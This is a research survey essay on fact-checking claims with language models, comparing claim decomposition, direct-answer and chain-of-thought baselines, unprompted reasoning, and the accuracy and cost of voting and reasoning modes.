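*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested whether splitting claims into separate facts helps when the evidence stays the same. It used about 13,000 claims from ten existing test sets, most of them written by language models. Nearly all were split into two to four facts. Each fact was checked against the same document as the whole claim, and a claim counted as supported only if every fact was. With splitting, GPT-4's balanced accuracy went from 75.3 to 75.6, and changes for seven smaller models built for fact-checking ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The paper concludes that splitting may still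 be necessary for finding evidence but may not be for judging it.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) searched Wikipedia or Google separately for each part of a claim, so splitting a claim changed both the evidence and the judging. On 382 claims from Wikipedia, splitting into the smallest facts raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8 to 56.9, but lowered that of a stronger checker from 80.0 to 71.1.

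Splitting also helped more with longer texts. Hu and colleagues built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of parts. Splitting single sentences into nine parts lowered F1 from 94 to 85. Splitting five-sentence texts into three or four parts raised F1 from 75 to 86, but splitting them into nine raised it only to 79.

They explain the pattern with a simple model:

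accuracy without splitting = *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(part) × (1 − *D*) × (1 − *R*)

*A* is how accurately the checker judges a text of a given complexity, and *e* is the chance that one search misleads it. *D* is the error that splitting a claim introduces, and *R* is the error that builds up over all the searches. A weak checker is much better on short parts than on whole claims, so splitting can help it despite the extra errors. A strong checker has little to gain because it already judges whole claims well.

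The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart, and Hu and colleagues did not measure them separately. A part that contains "his research" without naming the person is both a bad split and a bad search query. When they had GPT-4o look for such flaws and revise the splits from the method that splits most finely, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on 184 ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 it scored without splitting.

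Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, scored biographies written by 12 language models by the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. The same biographies got different scores depending on how they were split into statements. For example, a fine split of "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" gives four statements, two of which are true (he was a mathematician and a philosopher), so the score is 50 per cent. A coarse split gives "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic", which are both false, so the score is zero. The study did not measure verdicts.

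The studies conflict less than they seem to. Wanner and colleagues showed that the size of the parts changes a score, but that doesn't show whether splitting claims improves verdicts. When Akhter and colleagues repeated the same evidence for every part, they found little or no benefit from splitting, and Tang and colleagues found the same with an equivalent setup. Hu and colleagues gave each part its own evidence, but automatic searches chose that evidence and a model judged it, with errors at both stages.

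The explanation is incomplete, though, because matched evidence alone didn't produce a clear gain on the rumours, and the strength of the checker seems to matter at least as much. The type of claim matters too. Splitting can help most with claims where a name from one page is needed to find the next. Tang and colleagues' claims weren't of this kind, because they assumed that a single document could support each one.

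### An experiment that would separate the two causes

The missing test would save the documents that each method finds and then give the same saved documents to every prompt. A researcher would run self-ask and ProgramFC once on each claim, with their searches, and keep all the results. A direct prompt would then read them too. Four comparisons would separate the effects:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
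|---|---|
| Direct prompt with no documents, against direct prompt with results of one search on the claim | The value of evidence |
| Direct prompt with results of one search, against direct prompt with results of the follow-up questions | The value of better searches |
| Direct prompt against each reasoning prompt, all with the same documents | The value of reasoning about the evidence |
| Each reasoning prompt with all the documents together, against the same prompt with documents matched to each step | The value of the arrangement |

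Every set should contain the same number of paragraphs, as in ProgramFC's recall test, because otherwise the methods that search more would also get more text. The model would have to choose the sentences for each step and judge the steps itself. Akhter and colleagues' version with human labels could serve as a ceiling. Adding gold documents would show how much improved searches could help. Leaving out published fact-checks would keep the model from copying a verdict.

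Testing whether reasoning helps more with good documents than with poor ones would take more claims than comparing two prompts, because it means comparing two gains, each with its own margin of error. If the prompts disagree on 30 per cent of claims and the errors in the two gains are unrelated, detecting a 5-point difference between the gains takes about 1,900 claims. That is twice as many as detecting a single 5-point gain, and nearly twice the number of four-hop claims in HoVer's validation set.

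## What counts as an answer given without reasoning

Each comparison in that experiment uses a direct prompt as its baseline, but many models write out reasoning even when a prompt asks for the answer alone. Given the Interstellar claim, a model might write a sentence about Christopher Nolan's birthplace before its verdict. Its "direct" score would then include some of the benefit of chain-of-thought, so the measured gain would be too small.

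Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons with a direct answer. Only four limited what the model could write. The other 16 asked for the final answer, showed examples with answers alone or gave no instruction, and then let the model write freely.

### Asking for a bare answer and forcing one

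Ariel and colleagues compared two ways of getting a direct answer. In the requested baseline, they prompt the model to give only its final answer. In the forced baseline, they write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which leaves no room for written reasoning.

One of their questions was what to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When they asked a Qwen model for only the final answer, it wrote 84 tokens, including an explanation about reciprocals, and correctly gave 3/2. When they forced the answer, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. With chain-of-thought, it wrote 218 tokens and was right again.

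The researchers tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters each. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Every model answered every question with chain-of-thought and under both baselines, using 24 prompt templates that differed in wording and layout. The researchers held back HotpotQA until they had analysed the other three datasets, to see whether their findings carried over.

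The models often showed their working when instructed not to. On average, 43 per cent of their answers under this instruction on GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, ran past 16 tokens. The rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent on GSM8K.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. Another language model checked 2,525 of the requested answers and found a step towards the solution in 63 per cent of the long ones on GSM8K, 68 per cent on MATH-500 and 44 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Almost none of the short answers contained a step. On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0 per cent of the time, closer to chain-of-thought on the same questions (46.9 per cent) than to forced answers (17.7 per cent).

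The wording of the request also affected the length of answers. Nearly every GSM8K answer was long when the request gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it said not to show working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 per cent under all six wordings tested.

### How the baseline changes a ranking

Models differ in how often they reason unprompted, so the choice of baseline can change which of two models seems to gain more. Here is an invented pair:

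| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, forced | 30 | 30 |
| Share of requested answers that contain reasoning | 0% | 50% |
| Accuracy, requested | 30 | 55 |
| Accuracy, chain-of-thought | 70 | 80 |
| **Gain over forced** | **40** | **50** |
| **Gain over requested** | **40** | **25** |

Model B gains more from written reasoning, but its requested answers hide half of the gain.

Among the real models, the order flipped for 20 per cent of pairs on GSM8K, 21 per cent on MATH-500 and 18 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the template flipped the order for 4 to 8 per cent of pairs. On MATH-500, the order flipped even for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart under both baselines.

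The choice of baseline also affected whether results supported a well-known conclusion from 2022, that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six under the requested baseline and eight under the forced one.

The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba, run with its reasoning mode off. On all 398 of the MATH-500 questions used, it scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones. When asked for the answer alone, it still answered 79 per cent of the questions at length.

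### Correcting for unprompted reasoning

A researcher who has only forced answers can estimate what the requested baseline would have shown. Let *C* be accuracy with chain-of-thought, *F* accuracy with forced answers and *w* the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then:

requested accuracy = *w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *F*

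gain over requested = *C* − requested accuracy = (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*)

The estimate is therefore the forced gain multiplied by the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max it is 16.0 × 0.21, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Counting long answers requires no answer key, and 50 questions were enough to estimate *w* well on mathematics.

These are the results for Qwen4-Max on 100 questions from each benchmark:

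| Benchmark | Accuracy, requested | Accuracy, forced | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Long requested answers | Gain over forced | Corrected gain | Gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

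(On HotpotQA, an answer counts as long here if it has more than 64 tokens.)

The correction works less well for the open-weight models, whose long answers often contain no reasoning. On MATH-500, it cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 of 406 to 24, but on GSM8K it cut the number only from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

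### Why the correction failed on HotpotQA

HotpotQA is the closest of the four benchmarks to a fact-checking task, since HoVer's claims come from HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. Ariel and colleagues gave each model ten passages per question and left out yes/no questions, so even on this benchmark the models never had to give a verdict.

On this benchmark, chain-of-thought raised the median model's score by only 0.7 points over its forced answers. When gains are this small, minor differences between baselines can change how the models rank. Here, 21 per cent of model pairs switched order, and changing the template alone switched 13 per cent.

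The correction, which multiplies a gain of 0.7 points by the share of short answers, changes the gain by less than a point. Some models' requested and forced scores differed by far more than that for other reasons, including format. A fifth of requested answers had no usable answer box, and a strict scorer marks such answers wrong. Average requested accuracy was 41.8 per cent under strict scoring, compared with 49.3 per cent when the scorer accepted an answer anywhere in the reply. Unreadable direct answers make chain-of-thought look better than it is, while unprompted reasoning makes it look worse.

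Length was also a poor sign of reasoning, because the answers are often long names. Only 20 per cent of the answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and raising the limit to 64 tokens would have missed 87 per cent of those that did. After the correction, 88 pairs were in the wrong order, up from 84.

Choosing the wrong baseline mattered much less on HotpotQA than in mathematics. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that can use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and picks those with the largest gains. If the team ranked models by forced gains but then used them with a plain request for the answer, it lost an extra 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500 and 0.45 on HotpotQA.

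These results make it unlikely that unprompted reasoning explains the sceptics' findings. According to Ariel and colleagues, the study by Sprague and colleagues let models write freely in their direct answers, which could have hidden a gain from chain-of-thought on factual tasks. But on HotpotQA, the average gain of 0.9 points over requested answers became a loss of 1.3 points against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained more than language tasks, by 14.5 points when compared with requested answers and 18.2 points when compared with forced ones.

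### When the answer is a one-word verdict

Verifying a claim requires only a short verdict, and models seem to reason unprompted much less often when the answer is short. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting. Visible reasoning appeared in 5 per cent of replies to yes/no questions, 46 per cent for multiple-choice questions and nearly 100 per cent for open-ended mathematics. Telling the models to answer directly without reasoning cut the yes/no figure to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent.

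The format of the question accounts for much of this. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers so that the model had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, a task much like checking a claim. The share of Qwen3-32B's replies with visible reasoning fell from 87 to 37 per cent, while accuracy barely changed (77.8 and 78.9 per cent). Since more than a third of replies still showed reasoning, direct verdicts on numerical claims may often include some working.

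Solved examples that give only the answer also suppress reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions before each GSM8K question, the share of long requested answers fell from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent. A direct prompt that shows claims with their labels probably has a similar effect. In Gong and colleagues' tests, adding labelled examples to the direct prompt left Llama 3 8B's average score almost unchanged. If the model had been reasoning in its direct answers, the examples would probably have lowered its score, though they could also have helped in other ways.

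If 5 per cent of direct verdicts include reasoning, the correction would reduce a forced gain of 4 points to 3.8. Unprompted reasoning would then be far too rare to explain why gains on claims are usually small.

The average may hide a problem with harder claims, however. With its reasoning mode off and no further instruction, Qwen3-235B gave a strictly bare answer to 98 per cent of BoolQ's ordinary yes/no questions, but to only 69 per cent of StrategyQA questions, which need several unstated facts. Ariel and colleagues also found that models were more likely to answer at length when a mathematics question was harder. Suppose a model reasons unprompted on 10 per cent of two-hop claims and 50 per cent of four-hop claims, and chain-of-thought beats forced answers by 4 points on the two-hop claims and 8 points on the four-hop claims. Its gains over requested answers would be 3.6 and 4.0 points,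 so the results would show almost no extra benefit on the four-hop claims.

Lei and colleagues' figures for three Qwen3 models allow a comparison with direct answers that were actually given without reasoning. The "direct" columns give accuracy when the prompt forbade reasoning, and the models then gave a bare answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

| Model | StrategyQA, direct | StrategyQA, chain-of-thought | Gain | BoolQ, direct | BoolQ, chain-of-thought | Gain |
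|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 3.9 | 86.1 | 85.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1 | 75.7 | 3.6 | 89.7 | 89.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.4 | 78.9 | 4.5 | 90.7 | 87.3 | −3.4 |

Chain-of-thought gained about 4 points on the questions that combine facts and nothing on the others. StrategyQA has only 687 questions here, so each gain is close to its margin of error, but all three models improved.

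A model can also give only an answer when told to reason. When Lei and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to think step by step, it still mostly gave bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A researcher who didn't check the responses would have compared one set of bare answers with another and concluded that reasoning doesn't help.

Tests on claims are scarcer. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a fact-checking system built on Qwen3 models, which have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, accuracy was 75 per cent with the mode on at every stage and 54 per cent with it off. The 21-point gap is probably too large to be chance, but it reflects reasoning at every stage, not just in the verdict. The baseline may also have included reasoning, because *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that such models often reason in their replies even when the mode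 is off. With the mode off, standard training produced replies averaging 1,085 tokens on MATH-500, and a better training recipe cut them only to 585.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model judged claims less accurately when told to reason than when it answered directly. None of these tests measured both a requested and a forced baseline on the same claims.

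### Models that no longer let users switch reasoning off

On some flagship models, researchers can no longer switch reasoning off to get a direct-answer baseline. According to Anthropic's documentation, any request that disables thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error, although the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still allows thinking to be disabled at most of its effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from "low" to "max", with no "none", but the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra still offers "none".

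Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 determines when and how much to think. A request for a one-word verdict might therefore get no reasoning on an easy claim and a lot on a hard one, and the visible replies could look the same.

A researcher can ask for an immediate answer and check how many reasoning tokens the developer reports. Subramani did this in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* with 24 prompts, telling the model to give its final answer in its first token. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 replies.

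Astra still combined several facts. For one question, the model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then replaced names with descriptions, much as HoVer's annotators did:

| What the question names instead of Belgrade | Tries | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it names Belgrade) | 20 | 100% | 30% |
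| The last capital downstream on the Danube | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital on the longest river through Ulm | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The last capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 20% | 0% |

This is an informal test, and 50 tries at one question are weak evidence about other questions. But it suggests that a bare answer can rest on several steps the model never wrote down. Astra handled some questions with four or five hops, while every model in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Subramani suspects that Astra's design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly, gives it extra chances to look up facts.

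Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure this ability as the time people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. According to Subramani, early estimates put Astra at about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. If unwritten reasoning keeps improving, chain-of-thought will help less on multi-hop claims, even when compared with a forced baseline.

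### The case for each baseline

A baseline that asks the model for a verdict but leaves it free to reason shows what a user would gain from a reasoning prompt. A fact-checker who already asks a model for verdicts wants to know whether adding "think step by step" would make them more accurate. If the model already reasons unprompted, the instruction adds little, and a large gain over a baseline that forces an immediate answer would mislead the fact-checker.

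The forced baseline is better for finding out what written reasoning contributes. It hardly changes with the wording of the request, and it applies equally to models that reason unprompted and models that don't. It also suits a system that takes the model's verdict without letting it write anything else.

Forcing a model to answer can change its answer for reasons other than lost reasoning. On HotpotQA, a large DeepSeek model scored 0.8 points higher with reasoning than when asked for an answer, and 8.4 points higher than when forced to give one. Nearly all of the difference between those two gains came from short answers, so lost reasoning can't explain it. On MATH-500, one Qwen model did better when forced, scoring 36.2 per cent when the researchers asked for an answer and 50.7 when they began the answer for it.

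Lei and colleagues found a similar problem with yes/no questions. When they began the reply with "The answer is" and an open box, average accuracy across four models fell by 9.2 points. Much of the loss came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which left the box empty, unclosed or otherwise unusable in about 28 per cent of its yes/no replies. In one, it wrote the answer after the empty box, so the scorer marked the reply wrong.

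Restricting the model to the permitted labels avoids this problem. For claims, the model would have to choose between "supported" and "refuted" as its next words. When Ariel and colleagues allowed only the listed options on BIG-Bench Hard, the two baselines still disagreed on 21 per cent of pairs.

### What a settling study would report

A study of claim verification should state the exact wording of its direct prompt and whether the prompt included labelled examples. It should then score the same claims when the model is asked for only a verdict, when its output is restricted to the permitted labels, and when it uses chain-of-thought.

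For each model and number of hops, it should also report:

- the share of requested replies with reasoning before the verdict, since a reason written afterwards can't have affected it;
- the share of chain-of-thought replies without any reasoning;
- the share of replies in each condition that the scorer could not read;
- the number of hidden reasoning tokens, where the developer reports it.

Reply length should be a better sign of reasoning in claim verification than on HotpotQA, because a verdict is only a word or two. Someone would still need to read a sample of the longer replies to separate reasoning from restatements of the claim.

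Comparing the two gains doesn't require an unusually large sample. Both use the same chain-of-thought score, so the difference between them is requested accuracy minus forced accuracy. If the two kinds of verdict disagree on 30 per cent of claims, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,600 claims. Checking whether that difference grows from two hops to four would take more claims, but that comparison would show whether unprompted reasoning has masked gains on the longest claims.

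## What the extra accuracy costs

Even a gain over a fair baseline has to be worth the computation behind it. Chain-of-thought uses more tokens per answer than a direct prompt. Self-ask with a search engine and program-guided prompting also make several calls to a model for each claim. Voting then multiplies everything by the number of answers. In money:

cost per claim = answers × calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

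*ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) lists what developers charged in April 2026, when every OpenAI and Anthropic model on the list cost four to eight times as much per output token as per input token. For methods that reread long documents at each step, the apparent cost therefore depends on whether one counts only output tokens or input tokens too. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a method for checking mathematical proofs used about 8 times as many output tokens as an ordinary answer, but 19 times as many tokens in total. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the method would cost 11 times as much as an ordinary answer.

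### The early bills, and prices since

In 2023, Pan and colleagues reported that ProgramFC took four to five times as much computing time as having FLAN-T5 judge the whole claim in one step. Wang and Shu put FOLK's cost at about $20 per 100 claims through OpenAI's service. Running FOLK locally with a 30-billion-parameter Llama model took about 7.5 hours per 100 claims on eight A5000 graphics cards.

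OpenAI then charged $20 per million tokens for the version of GPT-3.5 that they used, so FOLK must have needed about 10,000 tokens per claim. Most of these were probably worked examples, which the system sends again with each call. If nine tenths were input, the same 100 claims would have cost this much at the prices in Schmidt's list:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 100 claims |
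|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $7.00 |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $3.75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, April 2026 | $0.75 | $4.50 | $1.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, April 2026 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.20 |

The real saving is smaller for models that reason before they answer, since users pay for those tokens too.

Someone who already owns a graphics card pays even less. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, Chungkham (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the 2,495 test claims of QuanTemp for about $0.80 of electricity. This is labeled a cost per claim in the thesis, but the formula used gives the cost of the whole set. Splitting every claim into questions raised the cost to $1.42 and lowered macro-F1 from 46.2 to 45.1. Splitting only the claims that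 a classifier labeled complex cost $0.87 and gave a macro-F1 of 47.7. Either difference in score could be due to chance.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. The 2025 AVeriTeC contest required systems to use open models and check each claim in under a minute, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). The winner took 54 seconds per claim and scored 0.33, on a measure that counts a verdict only if the evidence behind it is good enough. The fastest entry took 7 seconds and scored 0.20, the same score as the organisers' baseline, which took 34 seconds, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025).

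### The arithmetic of voting

Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, began as a way to improve scores in mathematics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, using 40 answers per question.

For a true-or-false verdict, the effect is easy to work out. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A vote over five answers is right if at least three of them are:

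10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Accuracy of one answer | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Majority voting improves accuracy only if the model is already right more often than not. Five votes raise a model's accuracy from 70 per cent to 84 per cent, but make a model that is right 45 per cent of the time worse.

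Voting works better on questions with open answers, because wrong answers can differ from one another and split the vote. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), a researcher draws nine answers from a set of 8 right and 12 wrong ones and takes the most common. The vote is right 20.5 per cent of the time if all the wrong answers are the same, and 97.8 per cent of the time if they are all different. When there are only two possible verdicts, the wrong answers are always the same, so the large gains from voting in mathematics are a poor guide to how much it helps with verifying claims.

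The table's figures also hold only if errors are independent, but a model that has learned a wrong birthplace will usually repeat it. Suppose a model always gets 58 of 100 claims right, always gets 22 wrong, and answers each of the other 20 correctly 60 per cent of the time, for an average of 70 per cent. Five votes help only with those 20, raising accuracy on them to 68 per cent. Overall accuracy then rises to 71.7 per cent, instead of the 84 per cent expected if errors were independent.

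In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) studied two small models that each answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting over repeated answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 66 per cent for Llama. The averages rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on most.

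### Voting on claims

Pan and colleagues gained about 1.1 points on average (their figure of 1.5 per cent is relative) by voting over five programs instead of running one. The largest gain was 2.8 points, on open-book three-hop claims. Voting would have gained far more if the programs' errors were independent, but the five programs for a claim probably contain similar questions, and the same FLAN-T5 model answers them all.

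The best test of repeated sampling on claims comes from Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*. They drew ten chains of thought for each of QuanTemp's 2,495 numerical claims, which have three possible labels: true, false and conflicting. They also trained a small model, which they call a verifier, to score each chain by how likely it was to lead to the right verdict. These are the macro-F1 scores:

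| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Most common of ten answers | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Answer that the verifier scored highest | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| The same, but only for claims judged complex | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

With ten times as many answers, Llama gained 1.4 points, which could be chance, and GPT-4o mini lost 2.2. On one claim, about the Republican Party's 1956 platform, nine of the ten chains reached the verdict "conflicting", but the verifier picked the one that reached the correct verdict, "true".

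The last row shows that the model's errors were strongly correlated. On roughly a quarter of the claims, none of its ten answers was right, whereas ten random guesses among three labels would include the right one 98 per cent of the time.

The verifier's gains are much larger, but the ten answers may not account for most of them. The verifier learned from QuanTemp's 9,935 training claims, and in Chungkham's thesis a model of the same size, trained to give verdicts directly, scored 51.3 with a single answer. That is within 2 points of the score from using the verifier to choose among ten of Llama's answers.

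Researchers are still pursuing this approach. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a contest in which entrants train a model to rank several chains of thought for each numerical claim and base the verdict on the highest-ranked ones.

Newer models seem to gain even less from plain repetition. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 250 HotpotQA questions. Going from one chain of thought to twenty raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question, and used about twenty times the tokens. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve, going from 98 per cent with one chain to 99.2 with three and 99.6 with fifteen. Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the results may partly reflect that model's mistakes.

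### Comparing methods at the same token cost

Repeated sampling is still a useful yardstick, because it shows what a method's extra tokens could have bought without the method's idea. Self-Refine, for example, has the model criticise and rewrite its own answer three times, which takes seven calls. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that each of seven such methods generated, then compared it with a vote over as many plain chains of thought as those tokens would pay for. The tests used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and 150 questions from each of two mathematics sets. These are the results for Self-Refine, in per cent:

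| Model and test | One chain of thought | Self-Refine | Voting at the same cost | Self-Refine minus voting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
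| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

Self-Refine used about five to six times as many tokens as one chain of thought and never scored higher. In 36 comparisons across all the methods and settings, no method was reliably better than voting, and in ten the method was reliably worse after correction for multiple tests.

Asking a model to judge its own answers was part of the problem. Mirzaei sampled eight answers and either asked the model to pick the best or took the most common one. Taking the most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher with the two smaller models, but only 1 to 2 points higher with the largest, which could be chance. Including input tokens in the comparison made the judging method look worse, because the model has to reread all eight solutions.

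More careful checking can give better results than a vote. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which the model lists the key claims behind each solution, checks each list separately and gives more weight to the solutions that pass. With 32 solutions per problem, Gemma 4 12B scored 88.75 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with 76.67 per cent for a plain vote over 64 solutions.

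None of these equal-compute tests involved claims, and Mirzaei did not include self-ask or program-guided prompting. Voting should work less well on claims, because wrong verdicts don't spread across many different answers. ProgramFC or FOLK might therefore beat a vote over direct verdicts that uses the same compute, but the 2023 papers compared them only with a single direct verdict.

### Stopping early

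A vote over five answers can stop once three agree, because the remaining answers can't change the result. If the answers are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time, stopping then takes 3.9 answers on average.

Looser rules stop sampling as soon as the early answers mostly agree. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that Loo describes, used up to 7.9 times fewer answers and lost less than 0.1 per cent of accuracy. A 2024 method with preset stopping rules used about 70 per cent fewer.

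The savings are smaller on hard questions, where answers agree less often. Bahuguna drew eight answers, stopped if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise took a vote among 64. This matched the accuracy of always drawing 64 to within 0.2 points, but used 63 per cent of the samples for Qwen and 71 per cent for Llama.

Early stopping reduces computation but doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. To improve accuracy, a system would have to know when the vote is likely to be wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how small models would perform with a perfect rule, one that uses the right answers to decide when to vote. It used 23 to 30 per cent of the computation of always voting and was 1.09 to 1.74 times as accurate. A real rule can't use the right answers, and agreement among a model's answers is a poor substitute. In Bahuguna's test, on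 the questions where a model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama.

### The price of a reasoning mode

Many developers now sell a built-in reasoning mode, so users can pay for longer reasoning without writing a special prompt. Schmidt tested six models with the mode on and off, on 100 hard multiple-choice questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance risks. The mode added about 3.5 points on average and cost about 2.5 times as much.

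Results varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85 to 98 per cent at 4.7 times the cost. Most of the other models gained one to four points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two. With 100 questions, only the Opus gain is clearly more than chance.

Choosing a different model can matter more than choosing a mode. Four models reached the top score of 98 per cent, and the cost of running the 100 questions ranged from about 9 cents for GPT-5 mini to more than $1.50 for the most expensive. Results may differ for claims, which are not exam questions, but a fact-checker could easily overpay by adding reasoning to an expensive model before trying a cheaper one.

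### The cost of one more correct verdict

To compare these options, divide the extra cost per claim by the gain in accuracy, written as a fraction:

cost per additional correct verdict = (new cost − old cost) ÷ (new accuracy − old accuracy)

FOLK cost about 20 cents a claim and scored 10.5 macro-F1 points higher than the direct prompt, so each additional correct verdict cost about $1.90 (0.20 ÷ 0.105). This estimate ignores the small cost of the direct prompt and treats macro-F1 as accuracy, which is reasonable when the labels are balanced. The table gives the other cases in extra answers or program runs, so those figures don't depend on prices.

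| Change | Extra per claim | Gain in points | Price of one more correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty chains instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, HotpotQA | 19 answers | 0.4 | 4,750 answers |
| Ten votes instead of one, Llama 3.1 8B, QuanTemp | 9 answers | 1.4 | about 640 answers |
| Ten votes instead of one, GPT-4o mini, QuanTemp | 9 answers | −2.2 | no gain to buy |
| Trained verifier choosing among ten, Llama 3.1 8B, QuanTemp | 9 answers | 8.4 | about 110 answers |
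| Five programs instead of one, ProgramFC | 4 programs | 1.06 | about 380 program runs |

FOLK is worth paying for when a wrong verdict costs more than $1.90. If an editor on $30 an hour needs ten minutes to catch and correct a wrong verdict, the error costs $5, and FOLK would pay for itself even at 2023 prices. But a platform that screens a million posts a day would have to spend $200,000 a day on it, and a wrong label on a post that few people read probably does less than $1.90 of harm.

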